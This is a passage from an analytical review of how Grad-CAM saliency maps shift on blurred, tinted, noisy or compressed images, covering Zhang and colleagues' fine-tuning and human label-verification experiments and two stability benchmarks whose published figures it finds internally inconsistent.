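In the captioning study, agreement was low even at σ = 1, a blur that few people would notice on a photograph of that size. The researchers suggest that captioning is a harder task. The comparison is also problematic because their caption maps explain an average over the words the network generated, so a slightly different caption changes what the map explains. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the caption was worded differently.

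In the classification studies with blur and colour shifts, agreement was higher when the network was more confident, so a user who can see the confidence already has part of the warning they would get from a stray heatmap. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the blurred-activity study with three other networks. Agreement was lowest for VGG-16 and increased through Inception v3, ResNet50 and Xception, in that order. The last three performed about equally well but differed more in agreement, so two networks with similar accuracy can have maps that move by different amounts.

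They tested other corruptions only in a pilot. Fog, snow and frost moved the maps moderately, while changes in brightness and contrast, noise and JPEG compression moved them little. They gave no numbers for these results, so the ranking is hard to use. It may reflect how much of the object each corruption hid rather than anything particular about fog.

The later results from *AR2* and from concept bottleneck models support the basic finding, but neither shows whether the explanation or the network is at fault.

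### Fine-tuning on corrupted pictures

The usual remedy for poor accuracy on blurred images is fine-tuning, or further training on blurred images with their correct labels. The map might return to the object as the network gets better at recognising it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks fine-tuned at a single level of corruption and others fine-tuned on a random mixture of levels. The table shows the change from the ordinary network to the mixed version at the most extreme settings.

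| Setting | Task performance | Clean-map agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, σ = 32 | +29% | +20% |
| Activities, σ = 32 | +140% | +44% |
| Captions, σ = 32 | +38% | +124% |
| Activities, deepest orange | +1% | −5% |
| Activities, deepest blue | −1% | −12% |

The finding that fine-tuning helps prediction much more than it restores the map is solid for the wearable-camera activity pictures and weaker elsewhere. On those pictures, fine-tuning more than doubled task performance under the strongest blur, but the correlation with the clean map was at most about 0.44, based on a maximum of 0.30 for the ordinary network. On objects, the difference between the two gains was small, and the version fine-tuned at a single level showed none, with both measures rising by 21 percent. On captions, the correlation improved more than task performance did, but it started very low and was still low after more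 than doubling.

In at least the object and caption studies, the researchers retrained only the last two blocks of Inception v3 and left the earlier layers, which detect edges and fine texture, unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole network might have moved the maps by a different amount.

Under colour shifts, fine-tuning barely changed task performance but lowered agreement at every tint, by 5 to 14 percent in the mixed version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tinted pictures were too similar to the originals to teach the network anything, but that the training still "significantly degraded explanation quality".

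But their own figures suggest that most of the loss comes from comparing two different networks. The standard for comparison is always the ordinary network's clean map, which the ordinary network matches perfectly when there is no tint. The fine-tuned network scored 0.84 on the same untinted pictures, and this 16 percent gap was bigger than the gap at any tint. The same thing happened in the blur study, where the mixed version scored 0.75 on sharp activity pictures, so retraining had changed the map before any blur was added. The new map may be worse than the old one, but a low correlation between them cannot show which is the better explanation.

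### Is the map wrong, or the network, or the user?

Zhang and colleagues concede that a moved map shows what the network considers important. If that is right, the map is not at fault, but the network or the user's expectations may be. The concession may, however, overstate how well the map reflects the network.

A Grad-CAM map depends on which output it explains. Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe taking the gradient of the probability, which depends on the rival labels too. With only two labels,

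P(fish) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_fish − S_dog))

and the gradient of P(fish) is P(1 − P) times the gradient of S_fish − S_dog. The factor P(1 − P) is the same in every cell, so it disappears when the map is rescaled. What remains is a map of the evidence for "fish" *over* "dog".

In the four-cell example, the weight on scales is now 2 − (−1) = 3 and the weight on skin is 1 − 2 = −1. After ReLU, the clean map is 0, 12, 0, 3 for face, body, hands and tail, and the blurred map is 0, 3, 0, 3. Their correlation is now 0.76 instead of 0.26, and the hands are blank instead of red. The network and both photographs are unchanged, so whether the hot spot "moved to the man" depended on a choice that no user would see.

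The probability map is steadier in this example, but it doesn't have to be. With ten labels, Grad-CAM for the probability subtracts an average of the other labels' weights, with likelier labels counting more. If blur turns "dog" from an unlikely label into the main alternative, the map for "fish" can change even though the evidence for "fish" hasn't. The new map still describes the probability accurately, but it would be a mistake to read it as "the network is looking at the man".

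Earlier research gives more general reasons to doubt the map before the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe work in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its saliency map but not its label, and other work in which researchers deliberately fine-tuned a network to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. They also note that Grad-CAM passes a well-known sanity check based on randomisation, which some other saliency methods fail. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) cites studies that found saliency maps limited and inconsistent as explanations. These findings don't prove that the maps of blurred photographs are wrong, but they do mean that a moved map alone is not enough to show that the network is at fault.

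There is still fairly good evidence that the network is at fault. Zhang and colleagues themselves blame it at one point, saying that because it never trained on blurred images, it was "learning spurious correlations with blurred pixels". Performance and agreement between the maps both fell as the blur increased, as one would expect if the network was getting worse at picking out the object. The network they trained to give blurred pictures the same map as clean ones also predicted better on blurred pictures, so those pictures still contained useful evidence that the ordinary network failed to use. In *AR2*, Zhang and colleagues build on the same idea for a different purpose, aligning the maps of clean and corrupted images during training to make the classifier more robust. This makes sense only if a moved map is often a symptom of weak features.

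Fine-tuning complicates this diagnosis. On strongly blurred activity pictures, the fine-tuned network did much better than the ordinary one, but its map remained far from the original. It may have used an unreliable background cue that happened to work on the test set. It could also have learned that a bicycle's handlebars are hard to make out in a blurred picture and that the general layout of the street is a better clue. In that case, it would make little sense to force it back to the handlebars just because a different network used them on sharp pictures.

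Users can reasonably expect the heatmap to land on the fish in a sharp photograph, and expecting the same in a blurred one isn't absurd, since the fish hasn't moved. People often recognise blurred objects from experience with sharp ones, and Zhang and colleagues want networks to do the same. They also argue that a map on the wrong object is useless to someone trying to verify a label, even if it describes the network accurately. But when a picture is so blurred that many people cannot recognise it, they need the sharp version to know where the evidence should be, and someone using a blurred camera doesn't have it. It would be better to tell users that corrupted pictures may have odd maps than to assume that the clean picture's map is still right.

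The real fish photograph suggests that the network is at least partly to blame. At σ = 16, someone who rejected the label "fish" because the heatmap was on the man would have been wrong, but had good reason to doubt the network, which had only 39 percent confidence in "fish" and switched to "dog" under stronger blur. A map identical to the clean one would have hidden that problem. This is only one photograph, though, and the five studies measured only task performance and similarity to the clean map. Finding out what the network was using would require covering the man and the fish separately in the blurred picture and comparing how much each change lowers the probability of "fish".

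## People checking labels on blurred photographs

A researcher can cover parts of a picture and run the network again, but someone using a camera has only the picture, the label and the heatmap to help them decide whether to believe the label. Zhang and colleagues studied that decision in two online experiments. They asked participants to imagine a smart camera that blurs its pictures to protect privacy, then labels each one and adds a heatmap.

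### Three maps for the same picture

Both experiments used the same ten photographs, one for each class in ImageNette, including a church, a dog, a fish and a garbage truck. Participants saw each photograph sharp, with weak blur (σ = 16) or with strong blur (σ = 32). There were three kinds of Grad-CAM map:

- The clean map came from the ordinary network running on the sharp photograph, even when participants saw a blurred one.
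- The corrupted-image map came from the same network running on the blurred photograph.
- The retrained network's map came from a second network, trained to give blurred photographs the same maps as sharp ones.

A real camera couldn't produce the clean map, which is there as an upper limit on what retraining could achieve.

Thirty-two people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, completed the first experiment. They saw each sharp photograph with its label and ticked the grid cells that mattered most for the label. On the next page, they saw the same photograph at one of the three blur levels, with all three maps side by side in random order, and rated from 1 to 10 how well each map represented the label.

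On blurred photographs, the corrupted-image map's correlation with people's ticks was 21 to 44 percent of the clean map's. The retrained network's map reached 69 to 79 percent. The clean map also had the highest rating, 7.8, followed by the retrained network's map at 6.0 to 7.2 and the corrupted-image map at 3.1 to 5.0.

These are measures of plausibility, and the set-up favoured the clean map. Participants had ticked cells on the sharp photograph, and the researchers had chosen photographs whose clean maps suited their labels and whose corrupted-image maps were visibly off under strong blur. Some of the gap between the clean and corrupted-image maps therefore existed before anyone took part. The experiment does show that people notice the gap, which a low correlation between two maps can't guarantee.

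The participants' comments show that they judged a heatmap by whether it covered the object, left out everything else and followed the object's outline. One praised a map because it "perfectly captures the shape of the ball". But a network might recognise a golf ball from a small patch of dimples, and a faithful map would then miss most of the ball and get a poor rating.

### Verifying a label through the blur

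The second experiment came closer to real use, because participants saw the blurred photograph first. Zhang and colleagues analysed 1,085 trials from 155 new participants, after excluding seven people who mislabelled most of the sharp photographs they saw. Each participant saw seven of the ten photographs, so nobody could work out the last labels by elimination.

In each trial, participants saw a photograph at a random blur level, the camera's label and one of the three maps. A note warned that the label might be wrong and the heatmap inaccurate. Participants then divided 100 percent among ten possible labels and "others", and the researchers counted the label with the largest share as the participant's answer. After rating the map, participants saw the sharp photograph and rated the map again.

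With sharp photographs, 99 percent of answers were correct. These are the results for blurred ones:

| | Weak blur, corrupted-image map | Weak blur, retrained network's map | Strong blur, corrupted-image map | Strong blur, retrained network's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 18.2% | 9.5% | 20.1% (average of all maps) | 20.1% (average of all maps) |
| Share given to the correct label | 75.4% | 82.8% | 68.5% (average of all maps) | 68.5% (average of all maps) |
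| How well the map represents the label (1 to 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Helpfulness of the map (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 | −0.49 | 0.60 |

Under weak blur, people made about half as many errors with the retrained network's map, and did about as well as with the clean map. Under strong blur, no type of map improved their answers. They still found the retrained network's map more helpful than the corrupted-image one, so people are evidently poor judges of whether a map has helped them.

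The evidence for better answers under weak blur is less strong than the halving suggests. The percentages and their standard errors imply roughly 22 wrong answers with one map and 10 with the other. If we treat the trials as independent, a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues made many comparisons, so they set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.001. The overall effect of map type on correct answers did not meet it (p = 0.043), and they found no significant evidence that this effect depended on the level of blur. The differences in ratings met the threshold easily. We can be fairly confident that people preferred the retrained network's maps, but much less confident that they made better decisions with them.

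The experiment also had no group without a map, so it doesn't show whether the better map helped people or the corrupted-image map misled them. If people with no map would have got 18 percent wrong, the better map helped and the corrupted-image map did no harm. If they would have got 10 percent wrong, the better map made no difference and the corrupted-image map misled them. These possibilities have opposite implications for whether a camera should display heatmaps at all.

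### How people talked themselves into an answer

Some participants used the map as a hint about where to look. One had trouble recognising the church until the map drew attention to its steeple. This was a sensible use of the map because the participant could then check the steeple in the photograph.

Others started with the label and used it to interpret the heatmap. One participant wrote that the heatmap marked "the exact spot where someone would hold a french horn". The label was correct, but if the camera had wrongly reported a French horn and the heatmap had fallen near someone's chest, the same reasoning would have supported the wrong label. Another participant wouldn't have expected a fish in the marked area, but was glad of the guidance and didn't doubt the label.

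When photographs were heavily blurred, some people deferred to the camera's label. One agreed with "french horn" because "without the heatmap and the suggestion, I would have no guess". Another suspected that the heatmap could be wrong because the picture was so unclear, which seems the better response.

Zhang and colleagues also found confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. One participant thought a corrupted-image map made a blurry garbage truck clearer, but after seeing the sharp photograph wrote that "it's in the wrong spot". Another complained that a clean map highlighted the wrong thing, then withdrew the complaint when the sharp photograph showed a dog. Both probably misjudged the maps at first because people judge a map against their own guess about what is in the picture, and blur makes that guess unreliable.

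The ratings fit this explanation. Participants rated clean maps 7.7 on average before seeing the sharp photograph and 8.3 afterwards, although the maps hadn't changed. The researchers don't count how many people reasoned in each way, so the comments are better evidence of how the check can fail than of how often it does.

People have been far less sensitive to bad maps in other settings. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) gave participants a model's estimates of people's ages from photographs, some with maps that clearly missed the face. Most participants called the explanations reasonable. Participants rated random maps 4.71 out of 7 and good ones 5.37, and the faulty maps did not significantly lower their trust in the predictions, even inaccurate ones. People in the blur experiments may have been more alert because they were asked about the map in every trial and the photographs used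 were ones whose maps had moved a lot.

### Why every wrong answer was a false alarm

Both networks labelled the sharp versions of all ten photographs correctly. They may have mislabelled some of the blurred versions, but participants always saw the correct label and the map for that label. For the man with a fish at σ = 32, a working camera would have displayed "dog" and its map, whereas the experiment's rule was to display "fish" and its map. Zhang and colleagues explain that they weren't studying the use of maps to find a model's errors.

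Participants were warned that labels might be wrong, but every label was correct, so someone who accepted them all would have scored 100 percent. The participant who accepted "french horn" for lack of a better idea got the answer right. The experiment could therefore produce only two of the four possible outcomes of a trust check, justified trust and false alarms (rejections of correct labels). The labels probably also contributed a lot to people's success under strong blur. People were right about 80 percent of the time, although about half the people in the pilot couldn't recognise pictures that blurred.

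The experiment didn't measure how often people accept wrong labels, and that rate could reverse the practical conclusion. Suppose a camera labels 1,000 weakly blurred pictures and gets 600 right. At the error rates in the table, people would reject 109 of the correct labels with the corrupted-image map and 57 with the retrained network's map, which is 52 fewer mistakes. But if the retrained network's map also raised the share of the 400 wrong labels that people accept by 13 percentage points, it would cause 52 new mistakes and cancel the benefit, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For a camera that gets 900 right, the share would have to rise by 78 points, so the retrained network's map would almost certainly be worth having. The acceptance rate for wrong labels therefore matters most when corruption has made the network unreliable, which is also when users most need the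 check.

The number is hard to guess because the second network learned to reproduce clean maps only for correct labels. Its maps for wrong labels could look convincing or absurd.

The choice of photographs also limits the results. The researchers picked corrupted-image maps that were slightly worse than average, to represent bad cases. They left out the more realistic wearable-camera pictures because many were poor examples of their labels (a view of the ceiling for "watching TV", for instance) and people in the pilot struggled to recognise some of them under strong blur. The difference between the maps would probably have affected people's answers less on typical blurred pictures.

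### Experiments that include wrong labels

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine degraded images, heatmaps and a classifier that makes mistakes, which are all needed to test whether heatmaps help people reject wrong labels on such images. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that the usefulness of saliency maps depended strongly on the AI's accuracy, but it found only limited evidence on how properties of the image affect it.

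Two experiments tested AI advice on labelling corrupted photographs, but neither included heatmaps. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants labelled photographs distorted by heavy noise, then saw a recommendation from VGG-19. The recommendations were the network's real predictions, so some disagreed with the participant's first choice. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) used 15 types of corruption and gave some participants a list of plausible labels instead of a single one. Showing heatmaps to only some participants would turn either design into the missing test of saliency maps as a trust check on corrupted images.

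The most similar recent test with heatmaps used undegraded photographs of skin. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without the AI's advice, which was correct for ten of them and wrong for two. Some saw only a prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation from a language model.

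| Change in people's accuracy with AI advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

When the prediction was wrong, people's accuracy fell 0.7 points more with the map than without it, so there is no sign that the map helped them catch errors. The difference is too small to show that the map did harm. Most of the drop came from the wrong prediction itself. Blur would probably make people rely even more on the camera because they could see less in the picture, but we can't tell how much from these results.

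Written explanations seem more persuasive than heatmaps. *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* found that people identifying dog breeds accepted wrong predictions more often when a written explanation accompanied the Grad-CAM map. In *Fool Me Once?*, healthcare practitioners relied too much on text explanations of chest X-rays, and adding saliency maps reduced this overreliance.

Some evidence suggests that saliency maps can make people more sceptical of a classifier. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people tried to predict which label a classifier would give an image. Saliency maps improved their predictions when the classifier was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Without a map, people tended to assume that the classifier would choose the same label they would, and the maps weakened that assumption. Such scepticism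 would help users catch errors but also increase false alarms.

A useful check would lower people's confidence in wrong labels and raise it in correct ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, found tentative evidence of this. After wrong predictions, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 on average with explanations and by 0.056 without them. After correct predictions, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without them. However, the standard errors were large, and the researchers say they would need more participants to confirm the pattern.

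Warning people in advance that blur can disrupt both labels and maps might also help. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI's predictions for 15 undegraded images of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The researchers told one group beforehand that slight blurring, rotation or changes in brightness could greatly alter the predictions and maps for the same lesion.

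The researchers compared people's trust in each case with six measures of the system's performance. On three measures, how closely trust matched performance differed significantly between the warned group and people who had seen no examples. But the warned group had also seen one confident and one unconfident prediction, and it did not differ significantly from a group that had seen both kinds without the warning. The set of 15 cases each person judged accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, compared with about 3 percent for what people had learned beforehand.

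## Two benchmarks of map stability under noise and compression

The camera experiments used only Grad-CAM, so they can't show whether another method would have produced steadier maps. Two benchmarks compare methods by stability, meaning how little their maps change when the image is altered. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, tested six CAM methods, and Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM, did best. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested Grad-CAM against three methods of other kinds, and Grad-CAM did best. However, both papers contain numbers that conflict with their own descriptions, and neither tests whether steadier maps are also more faithful.

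### From two heatmaps to one number

Sarkar and colleagues took 1,000 images from each of five collections: ImageNet, Caltech (everyday objects), Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds of cat and dog), Dogs vs. Cats, and a set of skin-lesion photographs. They used ResNet-50, VGG19, Inception v3 and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and combines information across them instead of sliding filters over it. They produced saliency maps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, Ablation-CAM, Eigen-CAM and XGrad-CAM, which averages the gradients of a feature map, giving more weight to its more active cells. They altered the images with four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks.

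For each image, the researchers:

1. divided the clean version into segments of similar colour, roughly 120 of them, and used the same segments for the altered version;
2. ran the network on both versions, recorded both labels and made a heatmap for each;
3. averaged each heatmap over every segment and ranked the segments from hottest to coolest;
4. compared the two rankings by rank-biased overlap.

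Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap for comparing lists such as search results. At each depth d, A(d) is the share of the top d items that the two rankings have in common. The overlap is a weighted average of these shares:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A(d), for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on

It runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The persistence p sets how quickly the weights shrink with depth, and Sarkar and colleagues set it to 0.9.

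The imaginary fish photograph can serve as an example, with its four cells as the segments. On the clean image, the order is body, hands, tail, face. After blur, the hands come first, the body and the tail tie, and the face is last. This is the calculation if the body wins the tie:

| Depth | Top segments, clean | Top segments, blurred | Share in common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | body | hands | 0 | 1 |
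| 2 | body, hands | hands, body | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | body, hands, tail | hands, body, tail | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | all | all | 1 | 0.729 |

For a short list, the weights don't add up to the total that the formula assumes, so *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains* (Kriebel, 2024) rescales them. Dividing 2.439 by 3.439 gives a rescaled score of 0.71. Two rankings of only four segments soon have every segment in common, which raises the score, whereas two random rankings of 120 segments would score about 0.08 on average.

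If the tie is broken in favor of the tail instead, the overlap drops to 0.58. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as document number, inflates the score because it puts tied items in the same order in both lists. This could matter for heatmaps because Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, so many cool segments may tie at zero. Sarkar and colleagues don't explain how they order these segments.

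They chose a ranking because differences between pixel values can be misleading. For one picture of a pet, a small change in the heatmap gave an overlap of 0.779 and a pixel difference of 0.289. A much larger change lowered the overlap to 0.502, but it also lowered the pixel difference to 0.237, when that should have risen. Like the Pearson correlation, though, the ranking doesn't reflect changes in a heatmap's overall strength.

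### A frozen map would have won

Sarkar and colleagues don't simply reward maps for staying the same. Their score is the product of two numbers:

- Consistency is the median overlap among images whose label stayed the same.
- Responsiveness is how well the overlap reveals that a label changed. If we pick one image whose label changed and one whose label didn't, it is the probability that the changed one has the lower overlap. Chance is 0.5.

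Suppose three images keep their label, with overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two change label, with overlaps of 0.7 and 0.3. Consistency is 0.8. There are six ways to pair an image that changed label with one that kept it, and the image that changed has the lower overlap in five of them, so responsiveness is 0.83 and the score is 0.67.

Here are the published scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with one added row for an imaginary map that never moves:

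| Method | Gaussian noise, low | Gaussian noise, medium | Gaussian blur, medium | JPEG, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.418 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.390 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.371 |
| HiResCAM | 0.365 | 0.344 | 0.339 | 0.343 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.235 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.650 | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| A map that never moves | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

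A frozen map has a consistency of 1. Its overlap is the same whether or not the label changes, so its responsiveness and score are both 0.5. This score is higher than Grad-CAM++'s in every column, although a frozen map contains no information about what the network did. Rescaling responsiveness so that chance counts as zero would be a simple fix.

Eigen-CAM is the closest real method to a frozen map because it ignores the class. When noise is too weak to change any labels, its stability looks like reliability. A map that ignores the label is then as steady as one that is stable because the label hasn't changed, and only a change of label can distinguish them. Sarkar and colleagues explain Eigen-CAM's fall from 0.650 to 0.215 this way, arguing that labels rarely change at low noise, so consistency dominates the score.

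The reasoning is sound, but the scores don't fit it. Consistency can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.650 requires a responsiveness of at least 0.65, well above chance for a method that supposedly ignores the label. And if responsiveness is at least 0.5, a score of 0.215 means a consistency of 0.43 or less, even though the paper describes Eigen-CAM's maps as almost unchanged by noise. Reporting the two factors separately would have settled this, but the main tables contain only their product. Even Grad-CAM++'s score of 0.419 could come from steady maps that reveal nothing about label changes (0.84 × 0.5) or from less steady maps that reveal a good deal (0.6 × 0.7).

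Responsiveness can also penalise a faithful map, because competing labels often share evidence. If noise changes the predicted label from one breed of terrier to another, a faithful map may still highlight the dog's face.

### Scores that should have been equal

Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM must produce the same heatmap on ResNet-50. Like the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. Grad-CAM takes a plain average of these gradients, XGrad-CAM takes a weighted average, and HiResCAM uses the gradients themselves, so all three give the same weights. Yet their scores in the table under Gaussian noise are 0.374, 0.236 and 0.344. Inception v3 ends in the same way, and its scores for the three methods differ by a similar amount.

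The severity tests also have problems. Gaussian blur had a σ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 pixels, compared with 8 to 32 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. At σ = 0.1, a neighbouring pixel gets about 10⁻²² times the weight of the central one, so the image doesn't change. The lowest level of motion blur averages each pixel over a strip one pixel long, which also changes nothing. In both cases, every overlap should be 1 and no label should change, so responsiveness could not be calculated. The paper still reports scores of 0.430 and 0.429 for Grad-CAM++.

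For all eight alterations and all six methods, the medium and high scores are identical to three decimal places. Poisson noise has low, medium and high scores, although the list of settings gives it no adjustable strength. Two further checks in the paper are suspiciously regular:

- With a different way of cutting images into segments, called SLIC, all 48 scores are exactly 0.001 lower than before.
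- For a second ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial attacks, all 48 scores are the same as for the ordinary one.

Separate measurements would almost never match like this, so the researchers probably made errors when processing or copying the results. These tables can't support Sarkar and colleagues' recommendation of methods such as Grad-CAM++ for noisy images, or show how much worse maps get as noise or compression increases. Testing whether a map responds to a change of label is still a good idea, and another group could run that test with the two factors kept apart.

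### Comparing maps only where the label survives

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare two saliency maps only when the network's top label is the same for both versions of the image, and they report the share of images that pass this filter. They argue that a saliency map explains one particular label, so a different label should come with a different map. If noise changes the label from "fish" to "dog" and the heatmap moves, the movement is evidence about the network and can't be counted as a fault in the explanation method.

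They applied five alterations, each at one strength: a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and JPEG compression at quality 40. Only the last three are corruptions in the sense of degrading image quality. The tests covered about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, and four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and a vision transformer.

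Besides Grad-CAM and LIME, the suite includes Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients for each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, and GradientSHAP, which estimates a similar quantity by random sampling. Three measures compare the maps:

- Structural similarity (S) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two maps.
- Rank agreement (R) uses Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the two rankings of all the values, and rescales it to (ρ + 1) / 2.
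- Top-100 overlap (J) divides the number of values that are among the 100 highest in both maps by the number that are among the 100 highest in at least one.

The overall score is the average of the three measures, (S + R + J) / 3. The measures can differ sharply. For the imaginary fish photograph, the overlap is 0 if we consider only the top cell, but the rescaled rank agreement is 0.82.

| Method | S, ImageNet | R, ImageNet | J, ImageNet | Overall, ImageNet | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, COCO |
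|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM had the highest overall score for all 12 combinations of network and collection. Because of the rescaling, an unrelated ranking scores 0.5 on R, which makes the other methods look better than they are. LIME's 0.582 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only 0.16, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar are too favorable when they describe its ranking as comparatively well preserved. Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to a high correlation of 0.93.

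Grad-CAM's top-100 overlap is much lower, but this is a demanding measure for a coarse map. On a convolutional network, each cell of Grad-CAM's seven-by-seven grid covers 1,024 pixels, so even 100 separate pixels would fill less than a tenth of one cell. A slight shift in the peak can therefore lower J a lot even when the highlighted region has hardly moved.

### Labels that almost never survive

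The filter discarded most of the images. Averaged over networks and collections, the paper reports survival rates of 34.5 percent for noise, 30.9 percent for rotation, 1.0 percent for JPEG compression, 0.8 percent for brightness and 0.1 percent for shifting. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* breaks them down, with these ranges across the four networks:

| Alteration | ImageNet | COCO | CIFAR-10 |
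|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70–73% | 63–91% | 12–29% |
| Rotation | 36–68% | 45–88% | 21–45% |
| JPEG | under 0.1% | under 0.1% to 11.7% | under 0.1% |
| Brightness | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% to 9.0% |
| Shift | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% to 0.6% |

It is hard to believe that brightening a photograph changes the label more than 99.9 percent of the time when strong noise changes it less than a third of the time. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen changed the brightness of ImageNet photographs by up to 95 levels out of 255, a range they chose because it reduced classification performance by about 10 percent. Multiplying pixel values by 1.5 and capping them at 255 changes no pixel by more than 85 levels. A fault in processing the brightened and compressed images seems more likely than the explanation Subramaniakuppusamy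 and Gajjar suggest, which is that brightening and compression disturb the overall distribution of pixel values more than noise does.

Whatever the cause, fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet photographs kept their label after JPEG compression, so there is almost no evidence here about compression. Those few are also very unlikely to be typical. The supplement's averages for each network give JPEG, brightness and shifting the same weight as noise and rotation, so three fifths of each ImageNet average rests on the few photographs that kept their label. The main paper also states that every test included at least 553 pairs of images, but the supplement's rates rule this out.

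The labels are also a problem on CIFAR-10 and COCO. The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images sevenfold but kept the networks' original output layers, which choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels instead of CIFAR-10's ten. For COCO, they attached a new, untrained output layer with 80 labels. Its weights were presumably random, as they normally are in a new layer, so the label for a photograph of a bus would be arbitrary.

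Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar reply that the mismatch doesn't matter, because the same output layer processes both versions of the image. That allows the two versions to be compared, but the comparison isn't relevant to a trust check, because nobody would check whether a heatmap supports a meaningless label. The untrained layer also weakens the case for using label survival as a sign of a robust network. With ResNet-50, 88.1 percent of labels survived rotation with the untrained layer on COCO, compared with 58.8 percent with the trained layer on ImageNet.

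The most useful results are therefore those for noise on ImageNet. The supplement's scores, averaged over the four networks, are 0.88 for Grad-CAM, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients, 0.58 for GradientSHAP and 0.50 for LIME. Grad-CAM scores highest on every network, though only narrowly on the vision transformer (0.82 against 0.77 for Integrated Gradients). It also scores highest under rotation, but those scores are harder to interpret because the suite compares the rotated photograph's map with the original map pixel by pixel. A heatmap that moves correctly with the object therefore gets a lower score. Tětková and Hansen avoided this problem by rotating the original map to match.

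Even the overall averages are uncertain. Grad-CAM's scores in the supplement average 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.64 on CIFAR-10, but the main paper gives 0.722 and 0.717. Gajjar's web page about *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives a global average of 0.718, which matches the supplement. Grad-CAM ranks first in every version, so its rank is more certain than the size of its lead.

The filter also changes what the scores measure. Zhang and colleagues found that maps moved less when the network was more confident, and images with confident labels are probably the most likely to pass the filter. If so, the images that pass would have steadier maps than the full set of noisy images. Someone who has only a noisy photograph can't apply the filter, because it requires the clean version for comparison.

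### A stable map can be wrong

A network can reach the same label from different evidence, so a map that stays the same when the label does is not necessarily more believable. In the photograph from the angling magazine, blur shifted the main evidence from the printed name to the man's hands. That photograph would pass the filter because its label stayed the same. A method that kept highlighting the name would then get a perfect stability score, while one that followed the evidence to the hands would score lower.

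The real fish photograph from Zhang and colleagues would also pass the filter at σ = 16, even though the network's confidence is low. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention, but do not test, requiring confidence to stay roughly constant, which would exclude such cases. This requirement would still not be enough, because a network can be equally confident for a different reason. They acknowledge that a method can be perfectly stable while highlighting irrelevant features.

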